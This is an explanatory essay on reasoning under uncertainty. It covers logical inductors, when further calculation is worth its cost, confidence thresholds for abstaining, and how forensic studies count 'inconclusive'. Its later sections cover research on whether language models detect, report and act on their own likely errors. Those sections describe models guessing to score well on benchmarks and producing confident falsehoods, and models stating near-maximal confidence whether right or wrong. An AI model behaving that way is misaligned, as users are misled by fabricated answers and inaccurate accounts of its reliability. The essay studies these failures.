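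A bookmaker's sure win shows that you are inconsistent only if the bookmaker uses nothing beyond what you already know. If you priced a one-dollar ticket on "prime" at 27 cents and one on "not prime" at 60, anyone could buy both for 87 cents and collect a dollar without working out whether the number is prime. Hacking's approach requires a credence of 1 only for truths you know. It requires your credence that one of two claims is true to equal the sum of your credences in each only when you know that the claims are incompatible. So you may give "prime" a credence of 0.27, as long as you give "not prime" 0.73.

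This requirement allows for unfinished reasoning but is very weak. Someone who glances at 1,000,003 and assigns 0.9 to "prime" and 0.1 to "not prime" also meets it, because the two credences are consistent, even though that person has ignored how rare primes are.

I. J. Good had recognised the problem of logical omniscience by 1950. He later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thinking alone. Chess was one of his examples. The rules and the position already determine whether White can force a win, yet a player might reasonably put the chance of winning at 60% after looking two moves ahead and at 85% after six. Good treated such changing probabilities as legitimate, but his idea doesn't determine which probability a player should have at each depth.

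### A market in theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues propose an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises them daily. They describe it as a market in which each statement is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner's credence is the price at which it must buy and sell. Meanwhile, a slow proof process releases theorems. By day n, for example, it might have released every theorem with a proof of n characters or fewer.

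The traders in this market are computer programs. On day n, each one reads the prices so far and places its orders, and its running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Both are calculated by valuing its shares under every combination of true and false that the theorems released so far allow.

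Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 100, the trader has risked no more than $50, and its total gains then grow by 50 cents a day without limit. A reasoner meets the *logical induction criterion* if no permitted trader can exploit its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a reasoner a logical inductor.

A trader can make money without knowing which statements are true. The buyer who paid 87 cents for "prime" and "not prime" together did not know whether 1,000,003 is prime, and a trader who kept finding such pairs would grow rich. Each trader can therefore correct one small inconsistency in the prices without understanding the rest.

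The criterion weakens the Dutch book test by limiting the bookmaker. Hacking limits the bookmaker to what the person knows, while Garrabrant and colleagues limit how fast it can compute. They also allow the reasoner to lose some money to a trader, as long as the trader's winnings don't grow forever.

They describe an algorithm and prove that it meets the criterion. It lists all the permitted traders, caps their losses and merges them into a single fund, with smaller and smaller stakes for traders further down the list. On day n it searches for prices at which the fund can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, however the open questions turn out. Such prices always exist because traders must adjust their orders gradually as prices change. The fund's daily gains are therefore at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which never add up to more than a dollar. If any trader in the fund could make unlimited profits,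 the fund could too, so no trader can.

### What holds only in the long run

Under this criterion, the price of each statement eventually settles, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The settled prices obey the ordinary rules of probability, with 1 for everything provable and 0 for everything refutable. Prices of statements that nobody can prove or refute settle between 0 and 1.

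A simple program could eventually get the provable statements right by giving every statement a probability of 0 and changing it to 1 when a proof arrived. Logical inductors do better because they can give theorems high probabilities before proofs arrive. For any list of theorems that a program can write out quickly, the probability that the inductor gives the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking the claims of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often gave no proofs. After enough of the claims have turned out to be true, Hardy can trust the next one before he has verified it.

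If no permitted trader can find a pattern in a list of statements, the inductor's prices approach the rate at which such statements are true. For instance, its price for "this distant digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents, assuming the digits are hard to predict. Your 0.072 for a number near a million follows the same principle. The inductor does better than this on primes, because by day n a trader has time to test by division whether n is prime, and the prices come to reflect the answers.

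A record of closely related questions contains much less information about a reasoner's calibration than its length suggests. Suppose there are groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 statements, and the statements in each group are either all true or all false, depending on a digit of π that nobody can yet compute. The right credence for each statement is 50%. But at least 1,000 of the 1,111 statements will turn out the same way, so a reasoner who said "50%" every time will look badly calibrated.

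None of this tells you what to believe about a single question by a deadline. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if you set all its prices to zero on day 23, or on any finite number of days, because no trader can make unlimited profits from finitely many bad days. The criterion applies to an infinite sequence of credences. Staffel's standard for transitional attitudes does apply to a single stage of reasoning, but it doesn't supply a number for that stage.

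You also can't calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for any provable statement, a day by which the statement's price would pass 99%, or any higher threshold below 100%. You could then determine whether any given statement was provable by searching for a proof while checking for a missed deadline. An unprovable statement would eventually miss one, because its price settles below 100%. But logicians have shown that no program can determine provability for every statement, so no program can compute these deadlines.

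Garrabrant and colleagues call their own account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm is extremely slow and doesn't choose what to think about. But Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list as a consequence that logical inductors come to trust their own reasoning strongly, and trust their later prices over their current ones. That is a good reason to keep thinking when the extra time and computation don't matter.

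### When more thinking stops being worth it

Thinking usually takes time that has other uses. Suppose you win $10 for saying correctly whether 1,000,003 is prime, and you value the time each division takes at 2 cents. You have ruled out the first six primes as divisors and now put the probability that the number is prime at 0.38. Your best answer is "not prime", which has a 0.62 chance of being right and so earns $6.20 on average. Finishing the divisions would earn you $10 for certain, which is $3.80 more. Trying the remaining 162 primes would cost at most $3.24, so it is worth continuing.

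You would decide differently if you looked only one step ahead. The next prime is 17. You will say "not prime" whether or not it divides the number, because a failure to divide would raise your credence only to 0.40. On its own, then, the division is worth nothing and costs 2 cents. The same is true of each prime until 43, the first whose failure to divide the number would raise your credence above 0.5. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald studied how programs should choose their computations, and one of their shortcuts was to value each step as if it were the last before acting. This saves a lot of work, but here it would make you stop too early.

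The value of a step also depends on what you have to report. If you must state a probability that will be scored with the Brier score, dividing by 17 helps immediately because it lowers your expected penalty from 0.235 to 0.226. A small change in credence makes a stated probability more accurate even when it doesn't change a yes-or-no answer.

If the prize is cut to $5, finishing is still better than answering now, but by less than 30 cents. Finishing gains you $1.90 on average. All 162 divisions would cost $3.24, but you can stop as soon as you find a factor, so on average you would need a little over 80, at a cost of a little over $1.60.

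But to find that average, you would have to work out the chance of reaching each of the 162 divisions and add up those chances. At 2 cents for each piece of arithmetic, this would cost at least as much as doing every division, to avoid a mistake worth less than 30 cents. (An even better plan is to stop partway and answer "prime" if you haven't found a factor, but finding the best place to stop takes even more arithmetic.) You could first estimate whether the calculation is worth doing, but that estimate also costs something.

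At some point you have to stop calculating and follow a rule of thumb, such as trying every prime below 100 and then answering. The rule will sometimes make you stop too early or too late, but when the choice is close, the mistake does little harm because both options are worth nearly the same. Careful calculation is more useful when a lot is at stake and it is very uncertain how much effort the thinking will take.

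### What to put in an interim report

Suppose two friends are estimating the probability that 1,000,003 is prime. Ann rules out 2, 3 and 5 as divisors and reports 0.27. Bob rules out only 7, 11 and 13 and reports 0.10. If you hear only their estimates, you might average them to get 0.19. If they also tell you which primes they tried, you can combine their work and get 0.38, which is higher than either estimate. If Bob had tried 2, 3 and 5 instead, his report would have added nothing, and you should have stayed at 0.27.

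An interim report should include what the reasoner has checked as well as the current estimate. Listeners can then combine the report with others, avoid repeating the work and notice if someone has skipped an obvious step.

A reasoner should also say what would change its estimate. You might report, "There's a 38% chance it's prime. I've ruled out factors up to 13, so it's prime unless a prime from 17 to 997 divides it." A listener can then work out that at most 162 divisions remain, and that any one of them could take the figure to zero, while each failure to find a factor will raise it only slightly. They can use the 38% if they have to act in the next minute, or wait for a definite answer if they have an hour.

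Few unfinished questions come with such a clear list of remaining steps. Fletcher can't say how many more times she would have to read her notes to solve the murder, but she can say which statements she has compared with each other and which she has read only once, so a colleague would know where to start.

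## How confident must a reasoner be before answering beats abstaining?

Una's logic test has no space for an interim report. She can write an answer or leave the question blank, and the better choice depends on the marking scheme as well as on her confidence. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a blank scores 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. If she has confidence p in her answer, writing it down has an expected score of

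p × 1 − (1 − p) × c = p − c(1 − p)

Suppose an exam gives 1 point for a correct answer, deducts c points for a wrong one and gives 0 for a blank. A reasoner whose answer has probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − c(1 − p) if it answers, which is more than 0 when p is greater than c/(1 + c). That fraction is the confidence threshold above which answering is expected to score better than abstaining. An examiner can also choose a threshold t first and set the penalty to t/(1 − t), which is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9.

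For someone who is 60% confident, the penalty makes all the difference:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Leave it blank |

Small penalties for wrong answers remove only the expected gain from blind guessing. If a multiple-choice exam has five options per question and deducts a quarter of a mark for a mistake, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.2. A student who picks at random breaks even on average, and one who can rule out a single option should guess.

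An exam can also give marks for blanks. If a right answer scores 6, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer 0, students should answer only when they are more than 25% confident. In general, the threshold is the gap between the scores for a blank and a wrong answer, divided by the gap between the scores for a right answer and a wrong one.

### Chow's reject option

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out this rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. A machine could name a character or reject it, leaving it for a person to read. Suppose the person's time costs 1 cent per character and a misread character costs 10 cents to correct. Compared with rejecting, a correct reading saves 1 cent and a misreading costs 9 cents more. The machine should therefore reject a character whenever its most probable reading has more than a 10% chance of being wrong, which is the same 0.9 threshold as before.

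In 1970 Chow studied the tradeoff between errors and rejections in machines that read characters. If the machine's probabilities are right, his rule gives the lowest possible error rate for any given rejection rate, because it rejects the characters the machine is most likely to misread. But as the machine rejects more characters, it discards more correct readings for each error it prevents. At a threshold of 0.9, the next characters rejected have about a 10% chance of error, so rejecting 100 of them prevents about 10 errors and discards about 90 correct readings. At a threshold of 0.99, preventing 10 errors means discarding about 990 correct readings.

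Computer scientists now call this selective prediction. They judge a system by its coverage, which is the share of questions it answers, together with its error rate on those answers. Take a reasoner with ten questions, whose confidence in its best answer to each is 99%, 96%, 92%, 88%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 40% and 30%. If it is well calibrated, it can expect to get seven right by answering them all. The table shows what it can expect at four thresholds:

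| Answers when confidence is above | Coverage | Error rate | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 30% | 7.00 | 4.00 | −2.00 | −20.00 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 16% | 5.85 | 4.70 | 2.40 | −4.50 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 9% | 4.55 | 4.10 | 3.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 4% | 2.87 | 2.74 | 2.48 | 1.70 |

For each penalty, the row with the matching threshold has the best score. Error rates alone don't determine which row is best, because a reasoner can always lower its error rate by answering fewer questions.

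Abstaining lowers the error rate only if the reasoner can tell which of its answers are more likely to be right. One that was 70% confident of every answer would have an error rate of about 30% however many questions it answered. The reasoner also needs good calibration to know when to abstain. Under a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, an overconfident reasoner that is 90% confident but right only 70% of the time will answer when it should abstain, losing an average of 0.2 points per question.

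### When "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake

Most tests of language models give no points for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so answering beats abstaining at any confidence above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring helps explain why models produce confident, plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations. For example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

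Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. They prove that it would make some errors even if the text contained none. Their proof shows that the model's error rate in producing statements is at least about twice its error rate in the easier task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, one should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would imitate the text very poorly.

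In the second stage, developers refine the model and could train it to express uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests discourage this. When wrong answers lose no points, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than a blank. A birthday picked at random, for example, is worth 1/365 of a point on average. So if two models have the same knowledge, one that guesses when unsure will score higher on average than one that abstains.

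Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". One of these, SWE-bench, checks whether a model's repairs to software pass a set of tests. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair response containing a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that adding a few hallucination tests will help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

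"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the confidence threshold and the penalty in each question. For example, a question might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a mistake loses 9 points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The paper also lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds. Some exams, such as India's engineering entrance exam, already state their penalties in the instructions.

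If the threshold is stated, one model can do best under every penalty. If it is hidden, a model that answers readily will do best when the penalty for mistakes is small, and a more cautious model will do best when it is large. Kalai and colleagues use the term *behavioral calibration* for adjusting correctly to the stated threshold. Suppose a tester asks the same questions at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. A model that is 60% confident of an answer should give it at 0.5 and abstain at the other two. The answers a model gives at 0.75 but not at 0.9 should be right between 75% and 90% of the time. The tester can check this even if the model never states a probability.

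A single confidence threshold may not suit every use, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film date. Kalai and colleagues agree that penalties should ideally match real harms, but think this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. They argue that even an arbitrary threshold allows fair marking if the question states it. That is a good defence of the marking, but a model's score at a threshold of 0.75 may be a poor guide for someone who needs a threshold of 0.99.

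*Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges that its three categories of response are too few. Its scheme counts a biography with one false date as an error, the same as one that is false throughout, and has no category for hedged answers or requests for clarification. Someone who says that Kalai's birthday is "sometime in autumn" has been honest and informative, but it isn't clear whether they have answered the question.

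The audit shows how developers score models, but not how much of the models' guessing results from that scoring. Even with better scoring, models might still guess often if they couldn't tell which of their answers were doubtful.

Later in 2025, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, repeated the criticism of right-or-wrong marking but claimed that hallucination is inevitable whatever developers do. For any list of models that a program can generate, they construct a set of correct answers such that every model on the list gets at least one wrong. But their proof counts any output that differs from the correct answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". So it shows that no model can answer every question correctly, but not that a model must state falsehoods, because it can abstain.

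### When "inconclusive" scores the same as a right answer

Forensic science has the opposite problem. Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun fired them, and can report an identification (the same gun), an elimination (different guns) or "inconclusive". Researchers measure examiners' accuracy with black-box studies, which record their conclusions, but not their reasoning, on pairs whose origin the researchers know. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) reports that these studies almost always count "inconclusive" as correct.

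In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) tested 173 American examiners on deliberately difficult specimens. On 2,842 pairs of bullets from different guns, the examiners made 961 correct eliminations and 20 false identifications, and reported "inconclusive" 1,861 times. On 1,405 pairs from the same gun, they made 1,076 correct identifications and 41 false eliminations, and reported "inconclusive" 288 times.

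Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, set out four ways of turning such counts into an error rate. Applied to these bullets, they give:

| How "inconclusive" counts | Error rate, different guns | Error rate, same gun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As correct | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Left out altogether | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| As half an error | 33.4% | 13.2% |
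| As an error | 66.2% | 23.4% |

The false-positive rate in the study by Monson and his co-authors at the FBI Laboratory could be under 1% or about two-thirds, depending on how inconclusives are counted. In a 2011 fingerprint study that Luby and Kadane reanalysed, the error rate for prints from different fingers was 0.1% with inconclusives counted as correct and 21% with them counted as errors. For prints from the same finger, the rates were 7.5% and 55%.

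Each way of counting inconclusives also implies a confidence threshold for answering. If "inconclusive" scores as much as a right answer, the threshold is 1, and an examiner who cared only about the score would never risk a conclusion. If it scores the same as a mistake, the threshold is 0, as it is for language models, and the examiner should always guess. Half credit gives a threshold of 0.5. Leaving inconclusives out of the score rewards examiners for answering only the easiest pairs. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case of a method that returns "inconclusive" for every pair, which is useless even though it never makes a false identification or a false elimination.

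Examiners don't simply maximise a score. Some laboratories forbid eliminations based only on fine marks, and 7% of the examiners Monson and colleagues tested were subject to such a rule. The examiners also knew they were in a study, and Luby and Kadane suggest that they may have been more cautious than usual because a low false-positive rate would help their profession.

Monson and colleagues defend how they counted inconclusives. Damage, dirt or a worn barrel can leave too few marks for anyone to reach a conclusion, and an examiner who says so has made no claim about the gun that could be false. Critics reply that this makes the published rates look too good. *The Neglected Error* (2024) cites the psychologist Nicholas Scurich's warning that an inconclusive is not "a pass". Albright (2022), in *How to make better forensic decisions*, objects that allowing inconclusives removes the hardest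 comparisons from the record, so nobody learns how well examiners would have done on them.

Both sides are partly right, because some inconclusives result from poor evidence and others from an examiner's caution or lack of skill. Scurich and Itiel Dror proposed separating them by asking a panel of experts, or the examiners as a group, which pairs contain enough information for a conclusion. But a group can be wrong. Monson and colleagues cite a study of palm prints with 45 cases in which one examiner made an identification but the consensus was that the prints came from different people, and the consensus was wrong in 36 of them.

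Luby and Kadane used a statistical model to estimate how much of the variation in "inconclusive" responses came from examiners and how much from the pairs they judged. For example, eight examiners might each judge the same four pairs, with a quarter of all their responses inconclusive. If two examiners said "inconclusive" every time and the other six never did, the variation would seem to come from the examiners. If all eight said it about one pair and none of the others, it would seem to come from the pairs. Real results fall between these extremes, which is why Luby and Kadane used a model.

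For bullets from different guns, they attributed 87% of the variation to examiners, leaving aside those who never made eliminations from fine marks. For fingerprints from different fingers, the figure was 20%. Counting those shares of the inconclusives as failures gives failure rates of 51% and 4%. These figures show how much examiners disagree about when to abstain, but a cautious examiner may be as skilled as a bold one and have a higher threshold for answering. Differences in training could produce different thresholds. Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2021), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, found stark differences in inconclusive rates between regions with different norms for training and reporting. The method would also miss any excess caution shared by all examiners, because it would attribute the resulting inconclusives to the pairs.

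An answer of "inconclusive" can also be evidence. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) reports that 228 examiners said "inconclusive" for 36% of pairs of cartridge cases from different guns but only 6.5% of pairs from the same gun. An "inconclusive" therefore multiplied the odds that the guns were different by about 5.6, which would raise a probability of 50% to 85%. A court that ignored an inconclusive finding would be ignoring evidence that favoured the defendant. In the fingerprint study, by contrast, inconclusives were about twice as common for prints from the same finger as for prints from different fingers, if one includes prints that examiners judged too poor to use.

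Guyll et al. and Swofford et al. recommend publishing how often examiners gave each response to same-source and different-source pairs. This is better than choosing one error rate because readers can apply whatever penalty suits their purpose. In the cartridge-case study, for example, examiners correctly eliminated 99.1% of the different-gun pairs on which they reached a conclusion, but only 63.5% of all different-gun pairs. A full table of responses provides both figures, though it can't show whether any particular inconclusive response was justified.

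### Abstaining with an exact estimate

An examiner who reports "inconclusive" may still have a definite opinion. Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues explain in *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?* (2019) that the report is a choice that depends on the value of each outcome. They give a correct identification a value of 1, a false one a value of 0, and "inconclusive" a value α in between, which they assume is the same whether or not the suspect left the mark. The expected value of an identification then equals the examiner's credence that the suspect left the mark, so the examiner should identify the suspect only if that credence is above α.

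To find α, an examiner can imagine choosing between a guaranteed "inconclusive" and a gamble that ends in either a correct or a false identification. If they would take the gamble only when the chance of a correct identification was at least 99.9%, α is 0.999. An examiner with this α and a credence of exactly 0.99 should say "inconclusive". The evidence may fully support that precise credence, but it is too low to justify the risk of a false identification.

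Abstaining is therefore no evidence for the imprecise view. An imprecise credence also doesn't always require abstaining. Suppose a wrong answer loses 3 points and someone's credence in their answer ranges from 0.8 to 0.95. Every probability function in their credal set puts the answer above the threshold of 0.75, so they should give it. If the range were 0.6 to 0.9, some functions would put the answer above the threshold and others below it. Maximin would then require abstaining, because answering has an expected loss of 0.6 points at a credence of 0.6, while the permissive rule would allow either choice.

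The threshold matters only because the reasoner has to give a full answer or none. If it can state a probability and is scored with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, it gains nothing by abstaining, as long as a blank on a yes-or-no question counts as a forecast of 0.5. An honest report then has a lower expected penalty than a blank at every credence except 0.5, where the two are equal. If blanks carried no penalty, forecasters would do best to leave every question blank, just as examiners do best by always saying "inconclusive" if it counts as correct.

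A stated probability lets each listener apply their own threshold. A detective might follow up a lead at 60%, while a jury should want far more before convicting. If a forensic examiner says only "inconclusive", both must rely on the examiner's threshold, which may suit neither. Many forensic scientists would prefer examiners to report how strongly the evidence supports each explanation and leave the conclusion to the court, as DNA experts have done since courts first used DNA evidence.

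## Do language models know when they are likely to be wrong?

To use a stated confidence threshold well, a language model needs an internal signal that identifies its likely errors, and it must use that signal to decide whether to answer or abstain. If a user asks for its confidence, it must also be able to report the signal accurately. A model can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, it may have a good signal but report 95% confidence in every answer, or it may report sensible percentages but answer even when its confidence is below the threshold.

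### Reading a model's confidence

Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model gives every possible next token a probability. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" measures how strongly the model favours option B. For longer answers, *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) averages the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. This average mixes certainty about facts with certainty about wording. A model asked for the capital of Australia may divide its probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", so each looks doubtful even if the model never names another city. Grammar alone may make most of the tokens in a long false sentence easy to predict, which raises the average.

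Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Farquhar and their colleagues developed in 2023 and 2024, avoids the wording problem. The model answers the same question several times, and a second program groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. The entropy of the groups' shares measures how much the answers disagree, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) explains that high entropy suggests confusion or a lack of knowledge. If six answers out of ten mean Canberra and four mean Sydney, the entropy is

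−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean Canberra, but it is also 0 if all ten mean Sydney. The method would have flagged DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday, but it misses any mistake that a model makes every time. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a test of this weakness, which compares each claim with 25 fresh answers to the same prompt and sorts the answers by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. The entropy across these three groups is 0 even when all 25 answers contradict the claim, so anyone using the score must also check whether the answers support the claim or contradict it.

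*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) traces some failures to the use of probabilities. A model first gives each token a raw score, then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Scores of 10 and 5 produce the same probabilities as scores of 2 and −3, so the probabilities don't show how high the scores were. The paper uses the raw scores instead and reports better error detection.

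Generating repeated answers also takes a lot of compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* reports matching earlier results with 41% fewer answers on average. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) claims that a score based on the token probabilities of a single answer does about as well as repeated sampling, across eight sets of questions and ten models. Neither method helps with a mistake the model makes confidently every time.

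The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. This requires no access to its internals, but the model may give the same high score for every question, or no usable score. In the vision-language study, SmolVLM, a small model, gave a readable score in only one of five trials, even with the best of three prompts.

Researchers can also use a probe, a simple formula that predicts whether an answer is right from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). Fitting one requires access to those activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. A probe may also learn patterns specific to its training questions, such as which topics the model got wrong, and then fail on new questions. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reports that probes fitted to predict semantic entropy generalized better to new tasks than probes fitted to predict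 accuracy, though they did not match sampling methods that use ten times as much computation. Even a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, which the model may not use.

### Is there a signal of error?

There is good evidence that language models have some internal signal of when they are likely to be wrong. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. For open questions, they had a model propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true, with encouraging results. They also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. This worked, but the predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

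In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) measured how often models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered each question correctly over 50 attempts. For one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, a probe of the model's internal activations explained 55% of the variation in this success rate on new questions. The prompt asked only for an answer and did not mention confidence.

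Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, gave 7,227 trivia questions to Google's Gemma 3 27B, which answered 75.5% of them correctly. When a right answer and a wrong one were picked at random, the right one had the higher token probability about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers then showed Gemma each of its answers and asked whether it was correct. Gemma labelled 98% of its right answers as correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

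Out of every 100 questions, Gemma rejected about eight wrong answers and one or two right ones, and confirmed about 17 wrong ones. About 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong, so a rejection was strong evidence of a mistake. A confirmation was much weaker evidence that an answer was right, because it lowered the chance of error only from about 25% to 18%.

Gemma can reject its own answers because the signal it uses to judge them is partly separate from the one that produced them. Its token probabilities alone would never lead it to prefer a different answer, since each answer was the one they favoured. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to how someone who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong. Among Gemma's wrong answers, token probabilities predicted which ones it would reject no better than chance, while its stated confidence predicted this fairly well.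 A probe of its activations predicted Gemma's verdicts better still, but those verdicts were often mistaken, so this doesn't show that the activations distinguish true answers from false ones equally well.

### Can models state it accurately?

The evidence here is weaker and depends heavily on the model and the prompt. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) studied models that developers had refined using people's ratings of their responses, in *Just Ask for Calibration*. This refinement generally worsened the calibration of Llama-70B's token probabilities. ChatGPT's token probabilities weren't available, so they estimated its confidence by sampling ten answers and compared that estimate with the confidence it stated. On a set of science questions, the calibration error (0 is perfect) was 0.26 for sampling and 0.23 for stated confidence. The error for stated confidence fell to 0.07 when ChatGPT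 had to name four possible answers and give a probability for each.

A confidence measure can be better calibrated but less informative. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had a lower calibration error than confidence estimated by sampling (0.02 against 0.08). After the researchers rescaled both, sampling had the slightly better Brier score (0.077 against 0.084).

Smaller models often do much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked for a percentage, state nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Miao and Ungar think such models have information about their own accuracy but fail to express it in their stated confidence. In Qwen's activations, they found that the direction that tracks accuracy is almost at right angles to the one that tracks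 stated confidence. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because activations along two directions at right angles can still rise and fall together across questions. When the model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the two directions became strongly opposed.

Models that write out long reasoning before they answer may also mislead users, who take the reasoning as a sign of competence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can change a model's internal confidence without necessarily changing how decisive it sounds.

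Models could also state their confidence purely by imitation, having learned phrases such as "I'm 90% sure" from human writing. A model might just repeat the figure that usually follows that kind of answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether the figure depends on anything inside the model in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, again mainly using Gemma. They examined Gemma's activations at the line break right after its answer, before it had read the request for a rating. When they replaced these with activations from a question on which Gemma had been unsure, its stated confidence fell, even though the text of the question and answer was the same. Swapping activations between two confident cases had no such effect.

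In another experiment, scrambling Gemma's internal record of its answer reduced its stated confidence to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations only at the line break recovered part of that confidence. Gemma's confidence rating therefore depends at least partly on an internal state that forms before anyone asks for the rating.

These experiments count against the idea that Gemma makes up a number only when asked, but they can't show what the internal state represents. It could be an estimate of whether the answer is right, or of how sure a person would sound after giving it. The two would usually agree, and would differ most on popular misconceptions, which people state with confidence. Tian and colleagues found that ChatGPT's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.39 on a set of questions about such misconceptions, compared with 0.07 on trivia. The most likely explanation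 is that models learn the words and the scale from people, and that their choice of words depends partly on an internal state that only roughly tracks accuracy.

### Do models act on their confidence?

A model could have a signal that it is likely to be wrong and still decide when to abstain on some other basis, such as whether a question looks hard. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They used 1,000 four-option factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010.

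In Phase 1, the models had to pick one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option and separately asked it to rate its answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The raw probabilities were far too extreme, so the researchers rescaled them using another 1,000 questions. For GPT-4o, this reduced a ratio of 99 to 1 between two options to about 3 to 1. Below, "confidence" means this rescaled probability.

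Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The models were told that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. They abstained more when their Phase 1 confidence was lower. For GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times as much effect on abstention as the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily it could be answered from Wikipedia.

The researchers then worked out the confidence at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain, which was about 38.5% for Gemma and 77% for GPT-4o. On the exam scoring described earlier, Gemma behaved as if the penalty for a wrong answer were 0.6 points, and GPT-4o as if it were more than 3. Neither model had a sharp cut-off. According to the fitted curve, Gemma abstains on about 61% of questions at 30% confidence, 34% at 50% and 15% at 70%.

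Abstaining based on confidence didn't make GPT-4o much more accurate. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% of all questions when it had to answer every one. If its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was the same in both cases, it answered about 60% of the skipped questions correctly when it had to answer them.

Phase 3 tested cause and effect by changing Gemma's activations directly. The researchers took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which this preference was slight, and calculated the average difference between its activations on the two sets. They then added this difference to, or subtracted it from, Gemma's activations on 500 other questions. At the strongest settings, adding it reduced Gemma's abstention rate from about 28% to 7.0%, with 53.7% accuracy on the questions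 it answered. Subtracting it raised the abstention rate to 66.5%, with 59.2% accuracy.

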